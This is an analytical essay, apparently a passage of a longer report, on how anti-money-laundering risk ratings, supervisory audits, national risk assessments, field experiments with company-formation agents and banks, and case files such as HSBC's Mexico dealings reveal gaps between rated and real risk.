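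The old definitions partly hid the contrast between sectors. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) records moderate ratings on both Outcome 3 and Outcome 4. Ten years later, Outcome 3 is rated high or substantial and Outcome 4 is rated low. Some of that change may reflect real change in the banks, but much of it is what one would expect from rating a strong sector separately from a weak one, and FATF calls the gatekeeper gap "longstanding".

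The rating for ownership transparency was low in both years, although the law changed twice in between. From January 2024, the United States required most companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned or controlled them. Within months, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country from non-compliant to largely compliant on the relevant Recommendation. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted domestic companies from this requirement, and the new evaluation has lowered that rating to partially compliant.

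The exemption removed nearly all companies from the requirement. According to Pycraft, FATF's assessors noted that the original rule would have covered 32 million companies, compared with an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year under the narrower one. Even those companies don't have to name owners who are US persons, and FinCEN doesn't check what they submit. The assessors accepted that American investigators can find out who owns a company in a complex case. But they complained that the information is too scattered and slow to obtain for authorities to look systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion.

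The assessors also concluded that the United States had not shown the narrower rule to be proportionate to the risks it had identified. A risk-based regime allows exemptions, but the government is supposed to have evidence that the exempted activity is low risk. The United States had identified risks from domestic companies and then exempted those companies. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026, after the assessors' visit, and has asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of reports already filed, about 15 million of which came from domestic companies. FinCEN says that deleting information the new rule would not require protects privacy and information security, which are real considerations but don't show that the companies are low risk.

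The Treasury presented the evaluation as recognition that the American system is effective, which is a fair description of nine of the eleven ratings. US agencies are meanwhile taking the risk-based approach further in banking. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals under which banks would direct more resources to higher-risk customers and the Federal Reserve would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. If these changes reduce needless paperwork, they would address one of FATF's complaints, but they would not affect the sectors outside the regime.

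The evaluation places the United States in enhanced follow-up, which is separate from the grey list, and gives it three years to complete key actions that include ending the exemption for US persons. Two low ratings would also have fallen well short of the six that made a country a candidate for the grey list in the fourth round. That test counted low-rated outcomes regardless of the size of the economy, so a gap in the world's largest economy counted the same as one in a small economy.

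### Do the ratings measure crime prevented?

A country can have many good ratings and still have a lot of money laundering, because FATF doesn't measure how much laundering its standards prevent. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) studied the third round of evaluations and found little attempt to establish whether the regime achieved its aims or whether its benefits justified its costs. By then, FATF had decided to add effectiveness ratings to its reviews of laws, partly to address this weakness.

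The same three scholars returned to the question in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018). They considered the fourth round more systematic but its use of data still inadequate. Assessors couldn't tell whether a country had reduced laundering, because nobody had credible estimates of how much took place. The national risk assessments examined in the paper also made little use of data. The paper warned that without better analysis, countries could dismiss unwelcome ratings as impressionistic or political.

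In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness: assessing outcomes or ticking boxes?* (2018), Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime policy, argues that many of FATF's outcomes are activities of a system rather than effects on crime. The current wording of the Immediate Outcomes partly supports this. Outcome 3 requires supervisors to supervise appropriately and firms to apply preventive measures, which are activities. Outcome 8, under which authorities confiscate criminal proceeds, comes closer to a result that matters in itself, though a large amount confiscated may reflect a large amount of crime.

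Pol's later article, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimates that the whole policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. That figure is less well supported than the criticism of the ratings. It relies on the same rough estimates of criminal income that make FATF's success hard to measure, and the amount of money authorities recover doesn't reflect crimes that people never attempted because they had no safe way to use the proceeds.

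Under FATF's 2022 assessment method, which governs the fifth round, assessors still judge how far a country achieves the eleven outcomes, given its risks and circumstances. FATF does not expect them to measure directly how well the country protects its financial system from crime. This is reasonable, since nobody could supply a reliable single number for that, but it means FATF accepts that the ratings measure something short of the final goal. In the 2022 report, FATF's president at the time, Marcus Pleyer, promised better collection and analysis of information.

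Inspectors in other fields also check activities when they can't count the harm prevented. A hospital inspector may watch whether staff wash their hands without knowing how many infections this prevents on a particular ward, but medical researchers have shown separately that hand-washing prevents infections. There is much less evidence that a country with a substantial rating for supervision has less laundering than it would have had with a moderate one. If tighter supervision of banks led launderers to use estate agents instead, the rating for the financial sector could rise while total laundering stayed the same.

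This criticism affects some findings more than others. The assessors' finding that most American lawyers and estate agents have no comprehensive duties can be checked against the law, without any estimate of criminal money. A finding that a supervisor has no up-to-date risk assessment can also be checked without one. It is much harder to say what a country has gained when its rating for bank supervision rises from moderate to substantial.

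## What audits of supervisors and risk assessments found

FATF's assessors judge whole countries. Other reviewers have examined individual supervisors or compared the risk assessments that supervisors rely on, and their findings show in more detail how supervisors get from a risk rating to an inspection.

### Bank supervisors in Europe

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank regulators, began reviewing anti-money-laundering supervisors in 2018, after scandals at Danske Bank and elsewhere. By 2024 it had reviewed 40 of them in four rounds, covering every country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. EBA staff examined three years of each supervisor's work, reading its documents and interviewing its inspectors, the financial intelligence unit, trade associations and a sample of banks.

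EBA gave no scores and didn't name the supervisors in its public reports, which may have encouraged candour but prevents outsiders from checking the results. The first round covered seven authorities in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *EBA unveils first results of its review*. EBA's *Report on competent authorities’ approaches to the AML/CFT supervision of banks* concluded that their approaches were "not always effective". EBA's *Third report on competent authorities’ approaches to the AML/CFT supervision of banks* (2023) found that by the third round, supervisors had more opportunities to exchange information with police and tax authorities, but few used them to improve their risk-based approach.

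EBA's *Final report on competent authorities' approaches* (2025) combines findings from the four rounds. Almost half of the supervisors had no supervisory strategy, a document setting out a supervisor's goals for several years and how it will use its staff to meet them. The rest had strategies that didn't fully follow EBA's guidelines. Most supervisors had an inspection plan, but EBA often found no clear link between a supervisor's strategy and its risk assessment. Some plans also made no allowance for new risks, so supervisors struggled to act on those that emerged.

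Most supervisors relied on one method, whatever they were trying to find out. For off-site checks, they most often cited a yearly questionnaire that the bank filled in itself. Many actively supervised only a limited number of banks and did too little to establish whether banks' controls worked.

EBA went back to the supervisors to ask what they had changed by March 2025. The table gives some of the results.

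| Weakness at the time of the review | Share of affected supervisors that had since dealt with it |
|---|---:|
| No supervisory plan | 75% |
| No supervisory strategy | 71% |
| Strategy not in line with EBA's guidelines | 64% |
| Weak cooperation with officials who check banks' financial soundness | 57% |
| Little practical use of an agreement with the financial intelligence unit | 38% |

Supervisors were better at writing missing documents than at working with other agencies, partly because cooperation needs two willing parties and many of those lagging behind had only recently been reviewed. A clear exception is that 90% of the supervisors EBA had criticised over how intrusively they examined banks said they had revised their approach. But most of these figures come from the supervisors' own letters and questionnaire answers, and EBA interviewed only some of those supervisors afterwards.

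The follow-up left out risk assessment and enforcement because new EU rules will standardise both, so it can't show whether supervisors got better at telling risky banks from safe ones.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, examined EBA and the European Commission. Its *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021) describes poor coordination, with powers split between several bodies that had few means of making countries apply the rules. According to FIN's *Damning report on EU AML efforts* (2021), EBA had found only one breach of EU anti-money-laundering law since 2010 and had never opened an investigation into a breach on its own initiative. The auditors also found signs that national interests had influenced EBA's high-level decisions. The heads of the national authorities that EBA reviews vote on its main board.

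The auditors also criticised the Commission's analysis of risks across the EU. Agence Europe's *EU money laundering supervision framework too fragmented, says European Court of Auditors* reports that the analysis had no geographical dimension and did not effectively prioritise risks. A risk assessment that doesn't set priorities is of little use for deciding where to send inspectors. Three weeks after the audit appeared, the Commission proposed a new EU anti-money-laundering authority, which is now taking over EBA's work in this field.

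### Professional bodies in Britain

In Britain, 22 professional bodies supervise most accountants and lawyers for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. The Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) has overseen these bodies since 2018. OPBAS is part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the supervision of financial firms from the Financial Services Authority (FSA).

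Legal Futures' *“Significant weaknesses” in legal regulators’ approach to money laundering* describes an earlier report in which OPBAS found that many bodies had no risk-based approach that effectively set priorities. In September 2024 OPBAS reported that none of the bodies was fully effective and that it had seen no material improvement in supervision, enforcement or the risk-based approach, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Damning report proves that urgent AML supervisory reform is critical* (2024).

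The latest report is more favourable. OPBAS (2026) read more than 5,000 pages of documents and rated six bodies in eight areas on a four-point scale. Only four of the 48 ratings were "effective", the top grade, and all four were for governance or record keeping. Thirty were "largely effective", 13 "partially effective" and one "ineffective". Five of the six bodies were largely effective in their risk-based approach, but three were only partially effective in supervision, and three in enforcement.

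In *OPBAS identifies areas where anti-money laundering supervisors can improve*, the FCA says the bodies OPBAS oversees are more effective than at any time since 2018. That may be true, but OPBAS assessed different bodies in its previous cycle, so the average scores are not directly comparable. OPBAS, which is part of the FCA, also has conflicting interests in the findings, since good results suggest that its oversight has worked and poor results support the government's plan to transfer the bodies' supervisory role to the FCA.

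The professional bodies put about 70% of their firms and sole practitioners in the low-risk tier and 8% in the high-risk tier. In 2023–24 they carried out 4,220 desk-based reviews and visits, enough to reach about a tenth of the firms, which OPBAS thought compared well with other supervisors. If they had reviewed each of the 3,170 high-risk firms once, they would have had about 1,050 reviews left for nearly 38,000 others, an average of one review per firm every 36 years.

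Because reviews are so few, accurate risk ratings matter a great deal. One legal body built an AI model to predict which of its firms might be involved in money laundering. The model had too little data on new firms, so it rated them all medium risk, and the body expected to wait up to two years for enough data to rate them better. Those firms were therefore unlikely to be reviewed early, however risky they were. OPBAS advised the body to inspect a sample of them in the meantime. It also recommends spot checks in every tier, much as the Hampton Review did in 2005.

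Some bodies didn't act on the ratings they had. One missed its own timetable for reviewing high-risk firms. OPBAS also criticised an unclear explanation of why firms had moved between the high and medium tiers, which changed how many assessments were required. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such firms had become safer or the inspectors had run out of time.

Other bodies did little to verify that their members complied. Some let firms choose which client files the inspector would see. Another found that a member had no proof of its customer checks, but looked at only about 1% of the member's client risk assessments. It then relied on the member's own declaration, with no clear evidence that it had followed up. OPBAS gives the extreme example of bodies handing a template to members that lack the risk assessment required by law. Once the member fills it in, the breach disappears from the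 record, even if nobody has thought about the firm's clients.

### The Dutch central bank looks at its own results

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, came to worry about the opposite problem, that banks were doing too much in the wrong places. It had penalised banks for weak controls, and by 2022 it had 28 of them repairing their systems. For its September 2022 report *From recovery to balance*, DNB surveyed the four largest retail banks, interviewed people in the industry and telephoned 31 customers who had contacted its information desk.

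In 2021, the four banks ended relationships with about 7,700 customers because of money-laundering or terrorist-financing risks. Many of these customers had a low or moderate risk rating. DNB saw little connection between the ratings and the banks' decisions to end relationships, and suggested that the banks' risk classification might be flawed.

The figures don't establish this suspicion, reasonable as it is, because most bank customers are low risk. Suppose a bank has 95,000 low-risk customers and 5,000 high-risk ones, and it drops 0.1% of the first group and 1% of the second. It will close 95 low-risk accounts and 50 high-risk ones, so about two thirds of the closures will be in the low tier even though a high-risk customer was ten times as likely to lose an account. Banks also closed some accounts after customers refused to answer questions, which the banks could not have known about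 when they first set the ratings.

The evidence on how banks behaved is more persuasive. Banks told DNB that they treated open-ended legal standards as fixed rules because they feared the supervisor would call them to account. They questioned politicians, and even politicians' children, in cases where DNB thought the individual's risk didn't justify it. DNB acknowledged that supervisors had watched closely for banks that underestimated risk, and accepted that they also had to look for banks that overestimated it. It promised that a sensible judgement that turned out badly would not necessarily count as a management failure.

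DNB's figures suggest that some of the extra caution may have been useful. Dutch banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from about 23,000 in 2017 to 263,000 in 2021. The share that the financial intelligence unit classed as suspicious was about 18% in both years, although it dropped to 9% in between. That share should have fallen if banks had simply reported more transactions at random. But the unit's classification is only an early filter, and the banks complained that their reports hardly ever led to criminal proceedings.

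After the report, DNB held round-table discussions with the industry, and the banking association published standards for lighter checks, according to DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2024-2025*. The results so far are modest. In December 2025 a further DNB study still linked the burden on customers to "tensions within a risk-based approach", according to AML Intelligence's *Compliance at Dutch banks can be a burden for customers, watchdog finds* (2025). Three months later the national audit office concluded that banks were spending huge sums with uncertain results. DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026) reports that about one in five bank employees now does anti-money-laundering work. The auditors urged ministers to concentrate checks on high-risk cases, which was already the aim of the risk-based approach when the Netherlands adopted it.

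### How countries rate their own risks

In *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (World Bank, 2022), Ferwerda and Reuter examined 11 national risk assessments that eight countries had issued before 2020. They chose countries with large financial sectors and experienced regulators, which were likely to produce the best assessments. They also interviewed contributors to five of the assessments.

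| Country | Main source of data | What the assessment produced |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Expert opinion | 198 ratings, for combinations of crime with sector or product |
| Italy | Expert opinion | Priorities for action in 20 sectors |
| Japan | Unclear | A list of low-risk transactions |
| Netherlands | Expert opinion | Ratings for ten laundering methods |
| Singapore | Unclear | A list of more vulnerable sectors |
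| Switzerland | Suspicious activity reports | Ratings for 18 sectors |
| United Kingdom | Expert opinion | Ratings for nine sectors and three payment methods |
| United States | About 5,000 closed cases | A list of laundering methods |

Expert opinion is a respectable source when collected carefully. Only the Dutch assessment gave the number of experts consulted. When experts disagreed, the Dutch averaged their scores, Canadian officials heard the arguments and decided, and the Italians required everyone to agree. Psychologists have found that face-to-face groups often follow the person with the highest status, who may not know the most. The United States had an unusually rich collection of cases but used them only as illustrations and published no table of what the collection contained.

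The countries all adopted FATF's terms but did not agree on what they were rating. Canada used "threat" to mean people and groups, while Singapore used it to mean types of crime. Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom assumed in effect that every sector faced the same threat, so a long analysis of crime did not affect which sectors they rated as riskier. Crime analysis affected the ratings only in Switzerland, through a formula that Ferwerda and Reuter consider debatable. Only the Netherlands explicitly tried to judge consequences.

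Ferwerda and Reuter propose a simpler definition of a sector's risk as the total amount laundered there in a year, which is the number of laundering events multiplied by the average amount laundered in each. Nobody can measure this total well, but evidence could at least contradict an official's estimate of it. The drawback for anyone concerned with tail risk is that the definition assumes harm rises with the sum of money, so a small payment connected to a terrible crime would hardly count.

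The published ratings were nearly impossible to test. None of the countries defined "high risk". Canada rated 16 of 27 sectors and products high risk and the United Kingdom rated three of 12, but these figures are not directly comparable because Canada rated risk before taking controls into account and the two countries had no common scale. No country systematically checked its sources against each other, for example by comparing the sectors that worried its experts with those that appeared in investigators' intelligence.

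Some countries also misread the data they had. Ferwerda and Reuter give the example of a Canadian official who notices that half of all suspicious activity reports involve money from the United States. If 75% of all transactions come from there, an American transaction is only a third as likely to prompt a report as one from elsewhere, even though the share of reports makes the United States look like a dangerous source. The official needs data on ordinary transactions to work this out, but the assessments concentrated on suspicious ones.

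Closed cases are misleading in a similar way, because they reflect what the police chose to investigate as well as what launderers did. Only the United Kingdom acknowledged this, explaining in its 2015 assessment that the police knew most about cash because they had spent years investigating it. British officials also treated experts' ignorance about a sector as a sign that it was vulnerable. This is a sensible defence against new risks, since it stops an absence of cases from counting as evidence of safety.

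In the abstract of *National assessments of money laundering risks*, a journal article on the same eight countries, Ferwerda and Reuter conclude that none "showed more than minimal competence at risk assessment". Most of the assessments were first attempts, and three of the countries have since published new ones that the study did not cover.

### How firms rate themselves

In 2025 the FCA reviewed how a group of regulated firms assessed their own risks. The group included building societies, investment platforms, payment companies and wealth managers, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA findings on risk assessment processes and controls*. The FCA's *Risk assessment processes and controls in firms* covers both how firms assess their whole business and how they rate individual customers.

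Most firms had the required risk assessment, but the FCA found that "few are identifying relevant risks" and fitting the assessment to their own business (quoted in Freshfields' *FCA highlights shortcomings in UK firms’ financial crime risk assessments*). Some wrote mainly about fraud or generic dangers and neglected money laundering, sanctions and corruption. Pinsent Masons reports that others rated themselves low risk, or their controls effective, without appropriate evidence. The FCA set out to collect examples of good and bad practice, so its findings don't show how common these failures are across the industry.

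### Box-ticking or weak measurement?

A careless official and a conscientious one with bad data can produce equally poor risk assessments, but they use them differently. An official who is trying to measure risk will record how they reached a rating, admit where the information is thin, and change the rating or the inspection plan when a serious case turns up in the wrong tier. If the aim is to satisfy an assessor, the official has no further use for the document after the assessor reads it.

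If a firm could swap its risk assessment with a competitor's and nobody would notice, the assessment isn't guiding its decisions. By this standard, many of the British firms were box-ticking. A small accountancy practice might reasonably use a standard form, because its clients are much like those of other small practices, but it would still have to enter information about its own clients.

The Dutch and British governments appear to have made an honest attempt at a difficult task. The Dutch published the scripts of their expert workshops and showed how far the experts disagreed, which made it easier for critics to find the faults in their method. Countries that gave almost no account of their methods are harder to judge generously. When Ferwerda and Reuter asked the team preparing Canada's second assessment how the first had been made, the team didn't know, because the colleagues who made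 it had left. Any office can lose staff, but this meant that Canada could not easily learn from its earlier mistakes.

The European supervisors are somewhere in between. Many had assessed risk without clearly using the results to plan their work, which looks like box-ticking. But the European Banking Authority (EBA) also found shortages of staff and skills. Many supervisors changed their methods after the EBA pointed out the problem, though the evidence for this was mostly what the supervisors themselves told the EBA.

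An untested rating leaves the regime exposed to new and rare risks, whatever the motive of the official who produced it. The remedy does depend on the motive, because better data and training would help an official who wants to know the real risks, but one who only wants to pass a review would use them to write a more impressive document.

There is a good argument for keeping written assessments even when they are bad. Almost no government published a national assessment until FATF made the risk-based approach compulsory in 2012. Despite their criticism, Ferwerda and Reuter consider the process valuable in itself because it brings together agencies that each have part of the relevant information. Both saw this happen while helping to prepare a national assessment. This is participants' testimony rather than a measured effect, but they had little reason to overstate the value of the process.

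In the World Bank's workshops, officials have to imagine that they are selling their country to a criminal as a place to launder money, and to recommend the best methods and sectors. According to Ferwerda and Reuter, this has often led to more realistic conclusions than filling in the Bank's spreadsheets. Writing an assessment down also lets others correct it. The FCA could tell firms that their low ratings lacked evidence only because the firms had written the ratings down.

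### Britain's single supervisor

The British government has decided to replace the professional bodies as supervisors with the FCA, which will take over about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service firms if Parliament passes the necessary law. The 22 professional bodies now oversee about 41,400 of these firms, and the tax authority oversees most of the rest. The FCA already supervises more than 16,000 financial businesses for anti-money-laundering purposes, so the number it supervises would grow almost fivefold.

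A single supervisor can apply one standard to everyone, and it doesn't depend on members' goodwill, as a professional body may. But the change could make supervision worse before it improves. Spotlight on Corruption, a British campaign group, warns that the professional bodies may do even less to inform firms of their duties while they wait to hand over the job, and that it isn't clear how well the FCA will fill the gap.

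The FCA will also inherit 22 sets of risk ratings. The legal bodies put 84% of their firms and practitioners in the low tier, compared with 67% for the accountancy bodies. Lawyers may really be safer, but each body uses its own method, and the largest bodies strongly influence the totals. The FCA can't combine these ratings into a single ranking without finding out what each body meant by "low".

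Even the number of firms is uncertain. In the seven years to 2023–24, the official count of supervised legal firms and practitioners ranged from 7,564 to 12,639, probably more because of changes in counting than because firms opened or closed. OPBAS found that one small accountancy body did not adequately understand the risk created by its many members who set up or administered companies and trusts. The FCA needs to know which firms exist, what they sell and to whom before it can rank them. Until it does, a firm may be in the low tier only because nobody has asked whether it sets up companies for other people.

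## Experiments: whether firms respond to risk and to inspection

Supervisors and FATF assessors mostly learn how firms treat customers by interviewing staff and reading files, and the firms know who is asking. Researchers can avoid this problem by posing as customers. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries, asking to buy a shell company.

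### Buying a company by email

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. Most have lawful uses, such as holding property. But a shell company can also open a bank account, and investigators who trace money to it may get no further if nobody recorded who owns it. FATF's standards require countries to ensure that authorities can find the real owner. In practice, this usually depends on whether the agent who set up the company checked the customer's identity.

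The researchers invented 21 consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what setting up a company would cost and what identity documents the agent needed. The low-risk consultants came from rich countries with little perceived corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Those meant to pose a corruption risk came from countries such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. Those meant to pose a terrorism-financing risk lived in Saudi Arabia, worked for Muslim charities and held Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizenship.

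Agents received randomly assigned emails, so a difference in the average response reflects the customer's profile. An inspector reading real files can't isolate this effect, because risky customers look for agents they expect to accept them.

In 48% of replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo document. That includes the 22% of replies in which agents asked for no identification at all. Agents asked for a certified copy in about a quarter of replies and refused the business in the rest. American agents, whom the researchers mostly analysed separately, were especially lax. They asked for certified identification in only ten replies from a sample of 1,722 American firms.

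The table shows how agents in the international sample treated the three customers. The last four columns are percentages of replies.

| Customer | Emails sent | Agents replied | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 55% | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 33% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 425 | 42% | 37% | 26% | 13% | 24% |

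Agents who replied treated the consultant from Uzbekistan much like the one from Norway. Findley and colleagues stress that the corruption risk made agents less likely to ask for certified identification. The share of all emails that drew such a request did fall, from 19% to 15%, but mostly because fewer agents replied. Among those who replied, the difference is under two percentage points, with a margin of error of seven or eight. The data are therefore consistent with a small increase in scrutiny, but not a large one. Comparing only replies could also mislead, because agents who answer a suspicious email may be less careful than those who ignore it.

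Agents responded to risk mainly by not answering. They ignored 45% of the emails from the low-risk customer and 58% of those from the customer who posed a terrorism-financing risk, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Most of the agents who never replied were probably not screening out risky customers, though, because about nine in ten of them also ignored a harmless enquiry that the researchers sent later.

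### Strictness and sensitivity

A firm's strictness is how much it demands of customers in general, and its sensitivity to risk is how much more it demands of dangerous ones. An agent who asks every customer for a certified passport is strict but insensitive to risk. An agent who asks for nothing and one who refuses everybody would show the same sensitivity in the experiment, although only the agent who asks for nothing is selling untraceable companies.

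Asking riskier customers for more documents doesn't offer much protection if other customers face few checks. If an agent asks Uzbeks for a certified passport and Norwegians for nothing, a criminal can claim to be Norwegian. The researchers did this by changing the name and a few details in an email. Sorting customers by risk works better when the agent has first verified who they are.

Agents' responses varied much more between countries than between customers. On average, a buyer would have to approach about 25 agents in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in rich ones. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. Findley and colleagues report that several countries that regulate these agents had near-perfect records. This is good evidence that agents can apply a strict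 minimum to everyone, and that poorer countries can afford to enforce one. The evidence doesn't show how much risk tiers would add to that minimum.

The experiment could also miss some of a careful firm's sensitivity to risk. If an agent asked everyone for certified identification and then investigated the risky customers more closely, the researchers would have recorded the same result for every customer. But agents asked for certified identification in only about a third of replies to the low-risk customer, so most could have demanded more from other customers.

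Some emails mentioned the rules or offered the agent extra money to keep the customer's identity confidential. Telling agents about FATF's standards made no reliable difference. Offering extra money reduced the share of emails that led to a request for certified identification from 19% to 14%. In the United States, saying that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure reduced the share that led to an offer requiring no identification from 11% to under 8%. Much of that drop came from agents not replying, but it suggests that agents respond more to a familiar enforcer than to a distant standard-setter.

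### What country ratings missed

The emails also provide a check on FATF's ratings. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) compared agents' behaviour with the grades FATF had given their countries for three Recommendations. The grades for customer checks by banks and by non-financial businesses explained almost none of the variation between firms, and the grade for ownership transparency explained less than 4%.

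These were older grades for countries' laws, so the result is weak evidence about the effectiveness ratings that FATF introduced later. A national grade also can't explain why two agents in the same country behave differently. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found a closer relationship by comparing whole jurisdictions, using a broader index of financial-secrecy and money-laundering laws. The index explained about 17% of the variation in compliance among jurisdictions with at least ten replies. The United States did far worse than its laws would suggest. Laws seem to matter, but grading them is a poor substitute for checking what firms do.

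The same paper reports a second round of about 5,400 emails in 2020–21, well after FATF's 2012 reforms. In this round, 10% of emails led to an offer without identification, up from 8.7% a decade earlier, and 5.6% led to a request for certified identification, down from 9.7%. Agents again showed little sensitivity to risk. The apparent decline in compliance may not be real, because the researchers had searched more thoroughly for agents the second time and some of the original firms had closed. But these figures give little evidence that the new rules improved compliance.

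### Asking banks for an account

Banks have compliance departments and can face enormous fines, so one might expect them to distinguish between customers much more carefully than company-formation agents, which are often small and unregulated. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, a 2021 conference draft, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe an experiment in which they sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks in almost every country, asking to open a corporate account.

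This time the researchers set up real companies in places with different reputations, including Australia and New Zealand for low risk, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, and the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles for offshore secrecy. For terrorism financing they used a Pakistani trust and a Pakistani company still awaiting registration. Some emails said the owner insisted on secrecy, and others mentioned the rules or penalties. The stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. The information in the emails was true, but the banks didn't know they were taking part in a study.

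Banks replied to 22.7% of the emails. About a quarter had answered a harmless enquiry beforehand, so most of the failures to reply again had little to do with risk. The Pakistani customers and those demanding secrecy received fewer replies and more refusals. Banks were also less likely to offer them an account, whether or not the offer required proof of the owner's identity. Findley and colleagues conclude that banks responded to risky customers by deciding whether to accept them rather than by checking them more thoroughly, a practice that becomes de-risking when banks apply it to whole classes of people.

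Before the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and most expected much larger differences than it found. The size of the business made no significant difference either, even though the largest turnover was 60 times the smallest. This counts against the explanation that banks knowingly accept risk when the customer is profitable enough. In a later summary, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that banks may follow "organizational scripts", routines that staff apply to everyone. Many of the replies were clearly templates, which fits this explanation.

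A routine that is strict on paper can still fail to identify a company's real owner. Of the replies in which banks asked for identity documents, about a third did not specify that the documents had to belong to that owner. A bank might therefore have obtained a genuine passport from the owner's representative and completed its file without knowing whose money it was handling.

The draft called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk, but *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, the later entry for the study's published data, describes them as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. The later wording is more consistent with the reaction to the Pakistani customers. It also allows for the possibility that some of the risk signals were weaker than the researchers intended. For example, a development consultancy registered in Bangladesh has one warning sign from FATF's list, its country,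 but is otherwise fairly ordinary.

The experiments measured only replies to a first email, so the larger uncertainty is what firms would have done next. A junior employee may send every enquirer the same list of documents, leaving a compliance officer to investigate the risky ones when they apply. Some agents do act as their replies suggest, however. According to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, an American radio journalist bought two companies in 2012, one through a Belize agent who checked the journalist's identity and one through a Delaware agent who asked no questions.

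### What inspections changed in Italy

If banks follow routines, a supervisor may be able to change those routines. The Italian study by Gara and colleagues, published by the Bank of Italy, followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, and 325 of them had an on-site inspection in that period. FATF's assessors rate whether inspections are frequent and well targeted, whereas this study could examine whether banks behaved differently after an inspection.

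The researchers mainly compared the quarter before an inspection with the quarter after it. Suppose an inspected bank's suspicious transaction reports rise from 20 to 26, while those of similar uninspected banks rise from 20 to 22. The researchers would attribute four of the six extra reports to the inspection, because the other two would probably have come anyway. To make the banks comparable, they gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and previous reporting.

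Inspections led to about 3.6 more reports per bank in the following quarter, an increase of 18%. The probability that a bank filed at least one report rose by about eight percentage points. Banks varied widely around these averages, however. The median bank filed two reports a quarter and the busiest filed 3,900. In a simpler version of the analysis, inspections added about two reports a quarter at banks with below-median transaction volumes and nearly eight at the others.

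The extra reports were about as useful as the old ones. Italy's financial intelligence unit scores each report from 0 to 5, and inspected banks filed about 1.6 more low-scoring reports and 1.7 more high-scoring ones. The high-scoring share barely changed. The crying-wolf model predicts a flood of worthless reports when fines are too high. That did not happen here, although Italian fines may have been below that level.

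Banks also score their own reports, and after an inspection the number they considered high-risk rose by 17%, compared with 7% for the rest. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either made a genuine effort to find riskier transactions or wanted to look as if they had. The unit's scores changed less, which gives some support to the second explanation. But the later journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), found that the increase included reports of interest to investigators, and found some signs that banks had become better at screening.

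Most of the effect came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. An inspection alone produced about one extra report, too few to distinguish from chance, and disciplinary action added about four more. A bank that passes an inspection has little reason to change, so we would expect this pattern if inspectors were identifying the right banks. It also means that the number of inspections a supervisor completes may be a poor measure of its influence.

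These results are less secure than those of the email experiments because supervisors chose which banks to inspect. If they picked banks whose reporting had been unusually low in the previous quarter, it would probably have recovered without an inspection. The researchers found that inspected and uninspected banks had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely, but supervisors may still have based their choices on information that the trends don't reflect. The effect of disciplinary action is even harder to assess, since the banks that received it probably had the most room to improve.

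Filing a report does not itself stop a crime, and the study did not measure how much laundering the extra reports prevented. It also compared inspected banks with uninspected ones, rather than risk-based inspections with random ones, so it is stronger evidence for supervision than for any particular way of targeting it. Supervisors could help researchers compare targeting methods fairly by choosing some inspections at random.

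## Case files: serious risks that had been rated low or not rated

Prosecutors and official inquiries have the power to read a bank's own files, so they can trace how it treated one customer over several years, which email experiments and quarterly counts of reports cannot show. Some of the most complete records concern HSBC, NatWest, Danske Bank and TD Bank.

### HSBC and Mexico

From 2002 to 2009, HSBC's American bank gave Mexico the lowest of its four country risk ratings, "standard". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published its inquiry in July 2012, found this hard to explain. The State Department had warned for years about drug money in Mexico, and HSBC's own staff had found hardly any compliance function at the Mexican bank HSBC bought in 2002.

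Mexico's rating turned off most automatic checks. Between 2006 and 2009, the American bank's software did not check wire transfers from customers in countries rated standard or medium, unless the bank had rated the individual customer high. For three of those years, the bank also stopped monitoring the banknotes it bought from other HSBC companies, because it trusted its affiliates and not because of Mexico's rating.

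As a result, HSBC's US bank failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers and $9.4 billion in banknotes from HSBC Mexico. Most of this money was probably legitimate, but prosecutors identified at least $881 million in drug proceeds. Traffickers sometimes brought cash to Mexican branches in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows.

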